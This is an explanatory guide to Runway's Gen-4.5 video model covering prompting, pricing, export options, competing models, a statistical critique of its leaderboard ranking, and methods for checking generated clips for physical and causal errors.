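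The *Runway* page on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, offers a little outside evidence on which instructions Gen-4.5 follows. It lists the model's rankings on a set of shared test prompts. Gen-4.5 tied for first of 28 models on a traffic light that had to change from red to green to amber, but tied for 23rd on a single slow orbit around a statue that had to end where it began. One prompt of each kind isn't much to go on, but a user who wants an exact full circle will probably need several attempts.

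### Comparing and revising

OpenRouter's median generation time for Gen-4.5 is about 92 seconds per clip. Generating four versions of a shot one after another takes about six minutes, though Runway's cheapest paid plan allows five generations at once.

It helps to generate several clips from the same prompt before changing it, because one bad clip may be bad luck. A fault that recurs in three out of four clips is more likely to come from the prompt or the image. The fixes below come from Retta, Runway's prompting guide and Runway's reference page on camera terms.

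| What goes wrong | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A walking person seems to glide, or the picture jitters | The prompt doesn't relate the camera to the person | Write "the camera follows her, matching her pace" |
| The camera drifts when it should be still | The prompt gives the model nothing else to move, especially in wide landscapes | Describe what moves in the scene, then add that the camera stays motionless throughout |
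| The clip cuts to another shot | There are too many events for the length, or the wording suggests a cut | Lengthen the clip first, then add "continuous, seamless shot" |
| The camera moves too fast | No speed given | Add "slow" or "steady", or a duration |
| Several camera movements blur into one | Stacked commands | Describe what each stage reveals, or make two clips |
| A still object moves | Motion blur, dust or a mid-action pose in the image | Edit the image |
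| Something in the prompt is missing from the clip | Weak wording | Expand it: "high angle" becomes "high angle looking down at" |

If a long prompt keeps failing, Runway advises cutting it down to the subject and adding the details back one at a time. This shows which detail causes the problem. Small faults may not be worth another attempt. For example, a slight wobble in a shot that should be still is quicker to remove with the stabilizer in ordinary editing software.

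A seed helps with these comparisons because it fixes the starting noise. A user can keep the seed, change one phrase, and attribute more of the difference between the clips to that phrase. Reusing the same seed, prompt and settings doesn't guarantee an identical clip, and Adobe promises only "similar" ones. Adobe and Cloudflare offer a seed setting, but Runway's guide to Gen-4.5 doesn't list one among the settings on Runway's website.

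For a scene longer than ten seconds, Runway suggests using the last frame of a finished clip as the first image of the next. An editor then joins the two clips and deletes the duplicated frame. This carries over the scene's appearance, but a single frame holds little information about how fast anything was moving, so the join is easier to hide when little is moving.

### Exporting

A Gen-4.5 clip is normally an MP4, a compressed file suitable for the web. Since 10 August 2026 users have also been able to choose ProRes, a much less compressed format for professional editing, or a PNG sequence, in which every frame is a separate image. Both preserve more of what the model generated, but the picture is still 720p. Choosing either raises the price from 12 to 17 credits a second.

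A user has to choose between MP4 and ProRes before generating a clip. Li (2026), in *Runway Gen-4.5 pricing*, points out that Runway can't convert a finished clip, so a user who picks the best of four MP4s and then wants it in ProRes must generate the shot again, and it may come out differently. A studio that needs ProRes therefore has to pay the surcharge on rejected attempts too. Li runs Magic Hour, a competing video service, but the arithmetic is easy to check against Runway's own prices.

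The feature also requires an expensive plan. Runway announced it in the changelog for the Pro plan and above, but its guide to Gen-4.5 now lists it only for Max, Enterprise and the discontinued Unlimited plan.

### What a job costs

The cost in credits is the number of shots, times the seconds in each, times the attempts per shot, times 12. With four attempts at each of the six bakery shots:

6 × 5 × 4 × 12 = 1,440 credits

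That is 120 seconds of generated video. At one cent a credit on Runway's developer interface, it costs $14.40, or 48 cents for each of the 30 seconds in the finished advertisement. The cost depends mostly on the number of attempts, and four per shot is an assumption. Two attempts per shot would cost $7.20, and eight would cost $28.80. Four attempts per shot in ProRes would use 2,040 credits.

Subscribers to Runway's website buy credits in monthly bundles, which Runway's *Choose the Right Plan for You* priced as follows in late November 2026:

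| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | Five-second attempts | Cost of each, if all credits are used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $15 | 625 | 10 | $1.44 |
| Pro | $35 | 2,250 | 37 | $0.93 |
| Max | $95 | 9,500 | 158 | $0.60 |

Paying for a year at once lowers the monthly prices to $12, $28 and $76. The free plan includes 125 credits, but you can't spend them on Gen-4.5.

The bakery job needs 24 attempts. Standard covers only ten, and Li reports that extra credits come in batches of at least 1,000. Pro covers all 24 with 810 credits left over, but these are useful only if the user has other work for them that month, because included credits expire on Pro. On Max, they roll over for one month.

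Runway sells credits for its website and its developer interface separately. The developer interface is cheaper for a single job like this one, even with its $10 minimum first payment, but it requires some programming.

Older guides often recommend the Unlimited plan, whose Explore Mode allowed unlimited Gen-4.5 clips at a slower speed. Runway closed that plan to new subscribers on 1 June 2026 and told existing subscribers they would move to Max after 30 November. Runway's guide to Gen-4.5 still mentions unlimited generations in Explore Mode, but new customers shouldn't count on getting them.

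### Was the price ever 25 credits a second?

Some guides wrongly list Gen-4.5 at 25 credits a second, about twice the price of Gen-4. That price was probably right at first.

The most detailed report is from Toolworthy, a directory of AI tools, whose review lists Gen-4.5 at 25 credits a second, alongside the correct rates of 12 for Gen-4 and 5 for Gen-4 Turbo. The review mentions Adobe's announcement of 18 December 2025 but describes the model as text-only, so its information dates from the weeks before image-to-video arrived on 21 January 2026. ModelsLab, which sells access to AI models, puts a five-second clip at about $1.25, which is also 25 credits a second at one cent each. This is weaker evidence because ModelsLab's sample code refers to a "Turbo" version of Gen-4.5 that isn't on Runway's price list, and ModelsLab may have taken the price from someone else.

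By 4 February 2026, a page by the billing company Metronome listed the price as 12 credits. If all these reports are accurate, Runway halved the price between mid-December and early February. Its changelog doesn't record a price change, and the company hasn't publicly explained one.

A price of 25 credits would be hard to reconcile with the launch page, where Runway promised "comparable pricing across all subscription plans" in the same paragraph as its comparison with Gen-4. ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* (2025) quoted the promise two days later, so Runway didn't add it afterwards. The promise could mean only that customers on different plans would pay similar rates. The more natural reading is that Gen-4.5 would cost about as much as Gen-4, in which case Runway broke the promise for the first few weeks and has kept it since. At the old price, the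 bakery job would have taken 3,000 credits.

### Where to use it

Besides Runway itself, Adobe, Cloudflare and OpenRouter give access to Gen-4.5, each with its own limits.

Runway's website is the most convenient option for someone working by hand. It has both frame rates, all six aspect ratios for images, and editing tools. The developer interface suits anyone generating clips in bulk, and it also offers the high-dynamic-range formats for an extra 20 credits a second.

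Adobe (2025) announced on 18 December 2025 that Gen-4.5 was available in its Firefly app. The Firefly video editor puts each clip straight onto the timeline. Users can add a first frame, but clips must be widescreen and last 5, 8 or 10 seconds. Firefly is therefore a reasonable choice for an Adobe customer cutting a widescreen film, but it is unsuitable for vertical video.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, offers the model to developers at 12 cents a second, the same price as Runway. It allows any whole number of seconds from 2 to 10 and all six shapes, and it limits prompts to 1,000 characters. OpenRouter also charges 12 cents a second but lists only widescreen and vertical. Neither is cheaper than Runway, so the reason to use one is that a developer's software already runs on it.

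### Price and features beside the competition

Runway's price list also covers many of its rivals' models, so their prices are easy to compare in one currency. The prices below are what Runway charged developers in late November 2026. Rivals may charge different prices on their own services.

| Model | Longest clip | Resolution | Sound | Ten seconds at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4.5 | 10 seconds | 720p | No | $1.20 |
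| Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 (Google) | 15 seconds | 360p to 4K | Yes | $0.70 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 (xAI) | 15 seconds | 480p to 1080p | Yes | $1.60 |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 30 seconds | 480p to 4K | Yes | $3.00 |

Kling 4.0, which always includes sound, costs $1.57 for a ten-second clip at its regular price. For the same length, Google's Veo 3.1 costs $4.00 with sound and $2.00 without.

In August 2026, RGB, an Iranian site that compares AI tools, checked the file that defines which requests Runway's developer interface accepts. It found an audio setting for Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.5 but none for Gen-4.5. This is stronger evidence for the "No" in the first row than a specification that simply doesn't mention audio.

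RGB concluded that Gen-4.5 was the cheapest of those three, which is still true, but Google's newer model has overtaken it on price. Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 costs 10 credits a second at 1080p with sound, less than Gen-4.5 costs for a silent clip at 720p. The gap widens for a customer who has to make up for what Gen-4.5 lacks. Sound effects from another model on the same interface add only 1 credit a second, but enlarging a ten-second clip to 4K costs $2.88 at 24 frames a second, more than twice the price of the clip. The total for a 4K clip is then $4.08 before any sound, against $2.10 for ten seconds of 4K from Gemini Omni Flash 1.2. (Subscribers to Pro and Max get unlimited 4K enlargement of video, so this applies mainly to developers.)

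On price and features alone, there is little reason to choose Gen-4.5 for ordinary clips. The reason would have to be how its clips look and move, or a studio's need for particular files. Among the video generators on Runway's price list, only Gen-4.5 and the editing model Aleph 2.0 can deliver ProRes, PNG sequences and high dynamic range directly.

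## Judging the claim that it is the top-rated video model

Price and features give little reason to choose Gen-4.5, so the case for it depends on how its clips look. The main evidence for this is the Video Arena ranking, which is the basis of Runway's broad claim to have "the world's top-rated video model".

The claim rests on a narrower result, a score on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking. Gen-4.5 had 1,247 points there on 30 November 2025, the day before the announcement. The Decoder's *Runway's Gen-4.5 edges past Google and OpenAI in text-to-video benchmark* gives the scores of three rivals: 1,226 for Google's Veo 3, 1,225 for Kling 2.5 and 1,206 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. According to ForkLog, Sora 2 Pro was seventh, so three other models ranked between it and Kling 2.5.

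Gen-4.5 led an Artificial Analysis ranking that covered only silent clips, a qualification that ETCentric included and Runway left out. Artificial Analysis ranks clips with sound separately, and in the silent ranking Gen-4.5 competed against versions of Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro without audio.

The leader on this board was already changing quickly. Kling 2.5 Turbo had taken first place only two months earlier, according to the press release *Kling AI's New 2.5 Turbo Hits No.1 in Artificial Analysis Leaderboard* (Get News, 2025).

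### How votes become a score

The two clips in a Video Arena vote always come from the same prompt. Artificial Analysis converts thousands of these blind choices into one score per model. The difference $d$ between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer the higher-rated model:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

With equal scores, $P$ is 50%. A 100-point difference gives 64%, and a 400-point difference gives 91%. Only the difference matters, so adding 500 points to every model's score on a board would not change the predictions.

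The scale comes from the Elo system used in chess, which updates two players' ratings after every game. That suits people, whose skill changes over the years. A video model stays the same between releases, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. Artificial Analysis now uses the Bradley-Terry model, which keeps the formula above but fits all the votes at once. It looks for the set of scores that makes this sum as large as possible:

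$$\sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times voters preferred model $i$ to model $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability the formula gives for that choice. The best-fitting scores are those that make the actual votes most likely.

This method can also rank two models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose voters prefer model A to model C 60% of the time, and model B to model C 57% of the time. The formula puts A about 70 points above C, and B about 49. A is therefore about 21 points above B, so voters should prefer A to B about 53% of the time.

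The calculation assumes that one number can describe a model. But voters might prefer model A's landscapes and model B's faces, and the result would then depend on which prompts they saw.

### How large the lead was

Gen-4.5's lead over Veo 3 was also 21 points, so voters would choose its clip about 53 times in 100. Its lead over Sora 2 Pro was 41 points, or about 56 times in 100. If a studio made all six shots of the bakery advertisement with both Gen-4.5 and Veo 3, viewers would prefer the Gen-4.5 version of 3.2 shots on average.

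It takes many votes to show that such a small preference is real. When two models are equally good, the share of votes for either one will fall within $0.98/\sqrt{n}$ of one half in 95% of samples of $n$ votes. For a share of 53.02% to fall outside that range, the sample has to be at least

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98}{0.0302}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}050$$

direct votes between the two models. Even then, chance would hide a true preference of this size about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 2,150 votes. The larger lead over Sora 2 Pro would stand out after about 280.

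Runway published no vote count or margin of error with its score, and neither The Decoder nor ETCentric reported one. Later leaderboards give a rough idea of what the margin might have been. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* showed margins of about ±9 points for models with 5,000 to 6,000 votes, and ±13 for a new model with 1,295. If the margin was ±9 for Veo 3 and ±13 for Gen-4.5, the margin on the difference between their scores would be about ±16, which is smaller than the 21-point lead.

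However, the June margins were probably too narrow. Artificial Analysis has since changed how it calculates margins to include the uncertainty in every other model's rating. Its *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* shows margins of ±14 in November 2026 for models with about 5,000 votes. Two margins of that size combine to roughly ±20, which would make Gen-4.5's lead over Veo 3 borderline.

A model's first score also calls for caution. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested four ranking methods on how well each predicted comparisons they had held back. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports that Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise it could make a newer model look stronger than it was. Gen-4.5 was new in November 2025, and its score came entirely from votes cast before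 its release.

Testing under code names could also let a company try several versions of a model and publicize only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Longpre, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that undisclosed private testing of several versions benefited a handful of companies on Chatbot Arena, a similar ranking of chatbots. If a company enters five equally good versions, each with a margin of ±13 points, the highest score will by chance be about 8 points too high on average. There is no evidence that Runway did this, and it says both of its code names referred to the same model.

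Later scores suggest that the launch score was somewhat high. Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis's scores from 6 April 2026. Magic Hour competes with Runway, but its figures look accurate because it lists Kling 3.0 Omni Pro at 1,231, close to the 1,234 on Artificial Analysis's own page from the same month, *Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis*.

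| Model | Score, 30 Nov 2025 | Score, 6 Apr 2026 | Gen-4.5's lead in November | Gen-4.5's lead in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4.5 | 1,247 | 1,227 | | |
| Veo 3 | 1,226 | 1,221 | 21 points (53%) | 6 points (51%) |
| Kling 2.5 | 1,225 | 1,213 | 22 points (53%) | 14 points (52%) |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,206 | 1,196 | 41 points (56%) | 31 points (54%) |

All four scores fell, but Gen-4.5's fell most, and its lead over Veo 3 almost disappeared. A lucky early score or a change in who was voting could explain this pattern. By April, voters liked silent clips from Gen-4.5 and Veo 3 about equally. Distinguishing a 6-point lead from a tie would take about 13,000 direct votes.

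### What the score leaves out

Each vote records which of two clips a person preferred, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. First place therefore shows that voters preferred a model's clips to the alternatives, not that the clips are good enough to use. The vote also doesn't test whether objects move as they would in reality, since a clip can be attractive and physically wrong.

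The score also doesn't reflect cost. If two models are almost equally popular and one costs half as much, the ranking still puts the more popular one first. Length and control affect the score only as far as they show in the clips being compared, so voters don't see that one model can make a 30-second shot or that another accepts keyframes. A text-to-video score is also poor evidence about image-to-video, the mode the bakery advertisement needs for its shots of the baker.

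The score reflects reliability only partly. A model that often fails will lose votes for its failures, but a user who makes four attempts and keeps the best one cares more about that clip than about the average. An erratic model that occasionally produces excellent clips could suit that user better than its score suggests, though the user would have to discard more clips.

For these reasons, a small test with one's own prompts is often more useful than a 20-point difference on a public leaderboard. A buyer could generate 20 pairs of clips and have a colleague hide the models' names before the buyer chooses between them. One model would need to win at least 15 of the 20 pairs to make chance an unlikely explanation. Generating 20 clips of five seconds each with Gen-4.5 costs $12 through the API. A test this small would miss a 53% preference for one model, but a difference that small is rarely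 worth paying for.

### Rankings that include sound

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the other prominent ranking, which ranks models with and without sound together. Models with sound led that ranking when Runway announced Gen-4.5. SiliconFlow's *Text to Video Models* lists Google's Veo 3.1 series first in December 2025, with 1,386 points, and all of the top three could generate audio. On 21 January 2026, LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2026) still had a Google model first, at 1,379, and an OpenAI model third, at 1,356.

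Gen-4.5 wasn't on Arena's leaderboard at the time of either result, so neither was a defeat for it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates its arrival to 2 March 2026, three weeks after Runway opened the model to developers. The earlier lack of developer access probably explains the delay. Gen-4.5's absence also means that Runway's claim to have the world's top-rated model rested on a ranking that excluded sound, while the main ranking that included sound had no score for the model.

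On 6 March 2026, Arena (2026) listed Gen-4.5 with a modest score of 1,214 points (±11) from 3,932 votes, which placed it 18th of 37 models. The leader had 1,381 points. Under the rating formula, voters would choose Gen-4.5 over the leader about 28% of the time.

CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI benchmarks, concluded from Arena's scores that sound makes the difference among the top-rated models. The Veo 3 scores give this some support. Veo 3 without sound had 1,257 points, while Veo 3 Fast, a cheaper variant with sound, had 1,351.

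But sound doesn't explain why Gen-4.5 was 43 points below the silent version of Veo 3 on Arena's board. That gap is well outside the margins of error and means voters would prefer Veo 3 about 56% of the time. On Artificial Analysis's silent board, Gen-4.5 started 21 points above Veo 3 and was still slightly ahead in April. A likely reason for the difference is that the two boards use different prompts and voters. Artificial Analysis uses a fixed set of prompts, while Arena's users write their own. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote an Arena prompt has been able to vote on the results. Before that, other members of its Discord community could vote too. Gen-4.5 may do better on the kind of prompt that Artificial Analysis chose, and neither board can show how it would do on a particular customer's prompts.

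By 7 September 2026, after 43,610 votes, Gen-4.5 was Runway's only entry on Arena's board and ranked 27th of 48. Its score had risen slightly, to 1,224, but the leader's was now 1,515, which implies that voters would choose Gen-4.5 over the leader only about 16% of the time. Gen-4.5 dropped in rank because newer models had entered far above it, not because it had become less popular against its old rivals.

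Artificial Analysis's separate leaderboard for clips with sound doesn't support Runway's claim either, because none of the 23 models it listed in June 2026 were from Runway. Sound can change a ranking considerably. Among silent clips, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 by 84 points, enough for voters to prefer it 62% of the time, but with sound the two were tied at 1,211 points.

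### Which models overtook it

Gen-4.5 held first place on the silent board for at most a little over three months. The earliest dated report of a successor, VO3 AI's blog post *Kling 3.0 vs Sora 2 vs Grok Imagine vs Veo3* (6 March 2026), says that Kling 3.0 had just taken the lead. VO3 AI sells video generation, and its post is weak evidence for the exact date. Another model may have passed Gen-4.5 earlier.

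A month later, Gen-4.5 was eighth. Magic Hour's copy of the scores has these models above it on 6 April:

| Place | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1,274 |
| 2 | SkyReels V4 | Skywork AI | 1,245 |
| 3 | Kling 3.0 Pro | Kling AI | 1,241 |
| 4 | PixVerse V6 | PixVerse | 1,240 |
| 5 | Kling 3.0 Omni Pro | Kling AI | 1,231 |
| 6 | Grok Imagine Video | xAI | 1,229 |
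| 7 | PixVerse V5.6 | PixVerse | 1,228 |
| 8 | Gen-4.5 | Runway | 1,227 |

The last four are within 4 points of one another, so their order means very little. But Seedance 2.0 leads Gen-4.5 by 47 points, more than twice Gen-4.5's lead over Veo 3 at launch.

HappyHorse-1.0 then entered the arena anonymously, as Gen-4.5 had, and Alibaba later confirmed that it was the developer. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that HappyHorse-1.0 led three of Artificial Analysis's four video categories, including text-to-video without sound. Infer's *Where models stand*, a list from spring 2026, gives HappyHorse-1.0 1,368 points and Gen-4.5 1,216. On those scores, voters would prefer HappyHorse-1.0 to Gen-4.5 about 71% of the time. Gen-4.5 is also eighth in this list, but Infer included only some models and left out PixVerse V6, so Gen-4.5's true place was probably lower.

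Artificial Analysis's own page confirms that Gen-4.5 had lost first place by 16 June 2026, although the exact date in March when this happened is unclear. The top five for silent text-to-video on 16 June were HappyHorse-1.0 (1,357), Seedance 2.0 (1,273), Kling 3.0 Pro (1,250), Grok Imagine Video (1,233) and Kling 3.0 Omni Pro (1,232).

Competition has grown since. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) describes a November 2026 ranking in which built-in sound is expected, clips typically run 15 to 30 seconds, and a model with downloadable weights is in the top three for quality. That model is probably MiniMax H3, which led Artificial Analysis's list of open-weight models with sound that month.

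### Why 1,247 means nothing on the present scale

Artificial Analysis has changed its method and no longer counts any of the public votes behind the launch score. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 2.1 of the method, which was in use in early December 2026.

The largest change is in whose votes count. In autumn 2025, members of the public could influence the ranking. Anyone can still vote in the public arena, but now only votes from private evaluators, whom Artificial Analysis screens first, affect the scores. About one matchup in five is a quality check with a strongly agreed-upon answer. If an evaluator fails these checks, Artificial Analysis discards every vote from that session. The change came in stages. As late as October 2026, the silent image-to-video ratings still included public votes from before 1 January 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V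 v1.1*.

Evaluators can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. They watch both clips at full size in one player and can switch between them. They also get short hints about what to look for, such as camera movement or how cloth behaves. This setup probably makes the votes more careful, though it also makes them less like a casual viewer's first impression.

The silent text-to-video board uses 500 prompts, spread evenly over combinations of use case (such as advertising, film and architecture) and capability (physics, anatomy, camera control). Artificial Analysis writes them to be difficult and drops any that no longer distinguish between models. It can publish a separate ranking for each category, which would show whether a model does well on product shots but badly on people.

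Artificial Analysis now uses ten-second widescreen clips as standard and shows them to evaluators at up to 1080p. It never enlarges clips from models with a lower limit, so Gen-4.5 would appear at 720p, with fewer than half as many pixels per frame as a 1080p rival. Some evaluators may prefer the sharper picture, so the score may reflect resolution as well as movement and composition. That is fair to a buyer who needs 1080p, but less useful for comparing movement and composition alone. A 720p model can still rank high: in October 2026, a 720p version of FLUX 3 Max was second among image-to-video models with sound, two points behind the leader.

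Artificial Analysis now sets Kling 3.0 Pro's score at 1,000 and scores every other model relative to it. The choice of 1,000 is arbitrary, and in June 2026 the same model had 1,250 points on the silent board and 1,093 on the board with sound.

A reader who misses this change could wrongly conclude that MiniMax H3 is worse than Gen-4.5, because it had 1,159 points on the version 2.1 board for clips with sound in November 2026, compared with Gen-4.5's 1,247. But a score of 1,159 now means 159 points above Kling 3.0 Pro, so evaluators would prefer MiniMax H3 to Kling 3.0 Pro about 71% of the time. Kling 3.0 Pro was itself ahead of Gen-4.5 on the silent board in April. The comparison between MiniMax H3 and Gen-4.5 is still inexact, because it combines a result for clips with sound and one for clips without.

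Subtracting 250 from the old score doesn't give a valid new score either, because the voters, prompts and picture size have changed along with the zero point. The spring scores allow only a rough guess. Gen-4.5 was then 14 to 32 points below Kling 3.0 Pro, and if that gap had stayed the same, Gen-4.5 would now have about 970 to 985 points.

### Whether Gen-4.5 is "currently" first

It is unclear whether Gen-4.5 is still on the silent board. With version 2.1, Artificial Analysis began counting only votes between models on a new roster. It said this would remove a few models from the leaderboard, but didn't name them in its description of the method. Even if Gen-4.5 is still listed, it is very unlikely to be at the top, since several models had passed it by April and stronger ones have appeared since.

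In November 2026, Runway's launch page still said that Gen-4.5 "currently holds the top position" in the text-to-video benchmark. That was true on 1 December 2025 and has been false since spring 2026 at the latest. The page shows its original date, so a reader could take "currently" to refer to that day, but Runway also uses the page to invite visitors to try the model now. A customer who arrives a year later has no reason to think the claim is only about the past. Runway could correct it by adding a date to the sentence.

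The claim that Gen-4.5 is "the world's top-rated video model" was too broad even at launch. It ranked first for silent text-to-video clips on one leaderboard, by a margin so small that voters would have chosen Veo 3's clip over its own 47 times in 100. Models including Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 have since overtaken it, and Runway has good reason to know this because it sells access to both.

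## Checking a clip for errors of cause, permanence and outcome

Runway claims "unprecedented physical accuracy" on its launch page, including realistic weight, momentum and liquids, but preference votes don't test these claims. On the same page, Runway admits three faults. Effects sometimes come before their causes, as when a door opens before anyone presses the handle. Objects vanish or appear, as when a cup is gone after something passes in front of it. Actions succeed too often, so a badly aimed kick still scores.

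The claims about weight and momentum can be true even if a clip contains errors of cause, permanence or outcome. Those claims concern how an object moves from one moment to the next, while the errors concern which events happen and in what order. For example, a ball can roll realistically but go into a goal it should have missed.

### How a clip can look right in every frame

Suppose a door starts to open six frames before a hand presses its handle. Each frame looks ordinary on its own because the mistake is only in the order of events.

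Training does little to discourage such mistakes, because the training objective averages the error over all the numbers in the latent, and the decisive detail may occupy very few of them. With Wan's compression, a ten-second 720p clip has 864,000 latent positions. A handle 40 pixels square that moves for eight frames takes up about 50 of them, or 0.006%, so it affects the average far less than the texture of the wall behind it does.

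Several 2026 benchmarks measured this gap between how a video looks and what happens in it, using models from other companies. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "outcome hacking" for videos that look correct in still frames but get the process wrong. It detects this by comparing a model's score on questions about what the frames contain with its score on questions about order and mechanism. *HumanScore* (2026) found a similar split in human movement. Across 13 models, its scores for anatomy and posture correlated strongly with standard measures of visual quality (0.67 to 0.96), but its scores for speed and smoothness correlated only weakly (0.19 to 0.35). *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated videos with simulated ones and found that a video that just repeated the first frame beat all ten models on three automatic measures of image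 similarity.

To find these errors, a viewer has to compare frames. In most editing programs, the arrow keys move one frame at a time, or about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames a second.

### Effects that come too early

An ordinary video model generates all the frames together, so it doesn't have to determine an earlier event before a later one. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) compares such models to renderers for this reason. If the prompt describes a woman opening a door, an opening door is likely throughout the clip, and the frames where the door is open can influence the frames where she is still reaching for it.

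The error can also survive the rest of the denoising process. He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *VGI-Bench* that later denoising steps mostly refine the model's early version of events and seldom correct it. A door that opens too soon in the rough version will probably open too soon in the more detailed final one.

An effect that comes before its cause is easiest to spot where two things touch, such as a glass that cracks before the ball arrives, a lamp that lights before the finger reaches the switch, or a ball that leaves before the foot meets it. You can check by noting the frame in which the cause first moves and the frame in which the effect begins. Motion blur can make either uncertain by a frame, so an effect that begins two or more frames before its cause is a more reliable sign of an error. It also helps to rule out other explanations, such as a door that was already ajar.

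Li and colleagues automated much the same check. They simulated scenes in which one object sets another moving, tracked each object in versions generated by ten models, and counted how often pairs of objects started to move in the right order. The simulated videos scored 99% on the same test. Nine of the models scored between 1% and 28%, and MiniMax H3 scored 54%. Objects that never moved counted as failures, so the low scores reflect missing motion as well as reversed order. None of the figures is for Gen-4.5.

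For a longer chain of events, such as a row of falling dominoes, marking the whole clip right or wrong doesn't show how much of it is correct. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) uses "causal depth", the number of steps a video gets right before its first mistake. If the first four dominoes fall in turn and the seventh then falls before the fifth, the depth is four. An editor may be able to use the clip up to the mistake.

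### Objects that vanish or appear

A video model keeps no list of the objects in a scene. While a hand hides a cup, no part of the picture shows the cup, so the model has to get that information from the frames before and after. If the connection to those frames is weak, the model may fill the space with bare wood, since a table without a cup is also likely, or with a different cup or two cups.

To check object permanence, a viewer can compare the last frame before an object disappears, either behind something else or because the camera turns away, with the first frame in which it should be visible again. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (2026) gave its human judges three separate questions that also work as a checklist: whether the object still exists, whether its movement continues properly, and whether it looks the same. A cup that returns in the right place with a different handle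 passes on existence and movement but fails on appearance.

Some things should also change while they are out of sight. If the camera leaves a running bath and returns five seconds later, the water should be higher. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests whether models including Veo 3, Sora 2 Pro and Wan 2.2 can show such changes. Filmmakers can easily miss the error, because water that hasn't risen looks like good temporal consistency.

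Asking a chatbot to check a clip is risky. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) used people to compare generated videos with reference animations, on the grounds that vision-language models don't understand hidden objects well enough to judge them. These models are better at identifying a simple outcome, such as which way a ball went.

### Actions that succeed too often

Runway hasn't said why Gen-4.5 is biased toward successful outcomes, but its training footage is one plausible cause. People film and share goals more often than misses, so a model trained on such footage will learn that shots usually go in. Cookery videos likewise rarely show failed dishes. Training for prompt adherence may add to the bias, because a prompt that mentions a footballer and a goal suggests a goal being scored, and a judge comparing clips may prefer the one with the satisfying ending.

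*MiraBench* (2026) documents a clear case of success bias in Wan 2.2. The instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, as it had in the real recording, but the model generated a clean, successful lift. The study attributes this to training examples in which most manipulations had succeeded. As is typical of success bias, the picture had no visible flaw, and a viewer could find the error only by comparing the action with its result.

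One way to check an outcome is to pause just after the decisive action, predict the result from direction, speed and distance, then play the rest. After a bad kick, the ball may bend towards the goal in mid-air, or the goal may shift or widen between frames. *NavDreamer* (2026), which tested whether video models could show a camera travelling to a target, reports a similar error in which the camera moved too slowly to reach a tree in time and a model sometimes generated a new tree right in front of it.

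A single goal proves little, though, because bad kicks sometimes go in. The usual method is to change one condition and see whether the outcome changes. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave 11 models pairs of nearly identical starting pictures that should lead to different results. In one pair, a ball should drop through a pipe in only one case, but seven models showed it dropping through in both. *SciWorldBench* (2026) found that models also repeated outcomes in scientific experiments. Writing the correct outcome into the prompt didn't eliminate the problem, and the best of six open-weight models still had a paired score of only 33.3%. *What-If World* (2026) used paired prompts to test nine models, none from Runway. The best, Grok Imagine, scored 51.7%.

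### A test of success bias with 40 clips

A reader can run a test of this kind on Gen-4.5. It needs one starting image: a footballer standing behind a ball, 11 metres from an empty goal, with open grass on both sides. The player should be still, because blur or a mid-kick pose would suggest a direction. The two prompts differ only in the aim:

> The footballer kicks the ball hard and low towards the centre of the goal. The camera stays motionless.

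> The footballer kicks the ball hard and low towards the open grass to the right of the goal. The camera stays motionless.

In *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), Rädsch, Asano and colleagues compare a good physics prompt to an exam question, which gives the set-up and the trigger but leaves out the answer. Both prompts leave out whether the ball goes in. They also follow Runway's advice to describe what should happen rather than what should not. The scene has no cone or flag on the right because a model might treat hitting it as a success.

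Generate 20 five-second clips from each prompt and keep them all. The 40 clips cost $24 on the developer interface. Before generating any, write down the scoring rule:

- **Goal:** the whole ball crosses the line between the posts.
- **Miss:** the ball passes outside the posts or stops short.
- **Unclear:** there is no kick, the ball vanishes, the picture cuts or the clip ends too soon.

Someone who can't see the prompts should score the clips in random order. If some clips are unclear, the write-up should give their number and two results, one counting them as goals and the other counting them as misses.

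Suppose 18 of the 20 well-aimed kicks score, 11 of the 20 badly aimed ones do too, and no clips are unclear. (These results are invented.) With so few clips, each percentage is uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a 95% range for a share $p$ of $n$ clips:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

It suits this case better than the simpler "plus or minus" formula, which would put the top of the range for 18 out of 20 above 100%.

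| Aim | Goals | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the goal | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Grass to the right | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |

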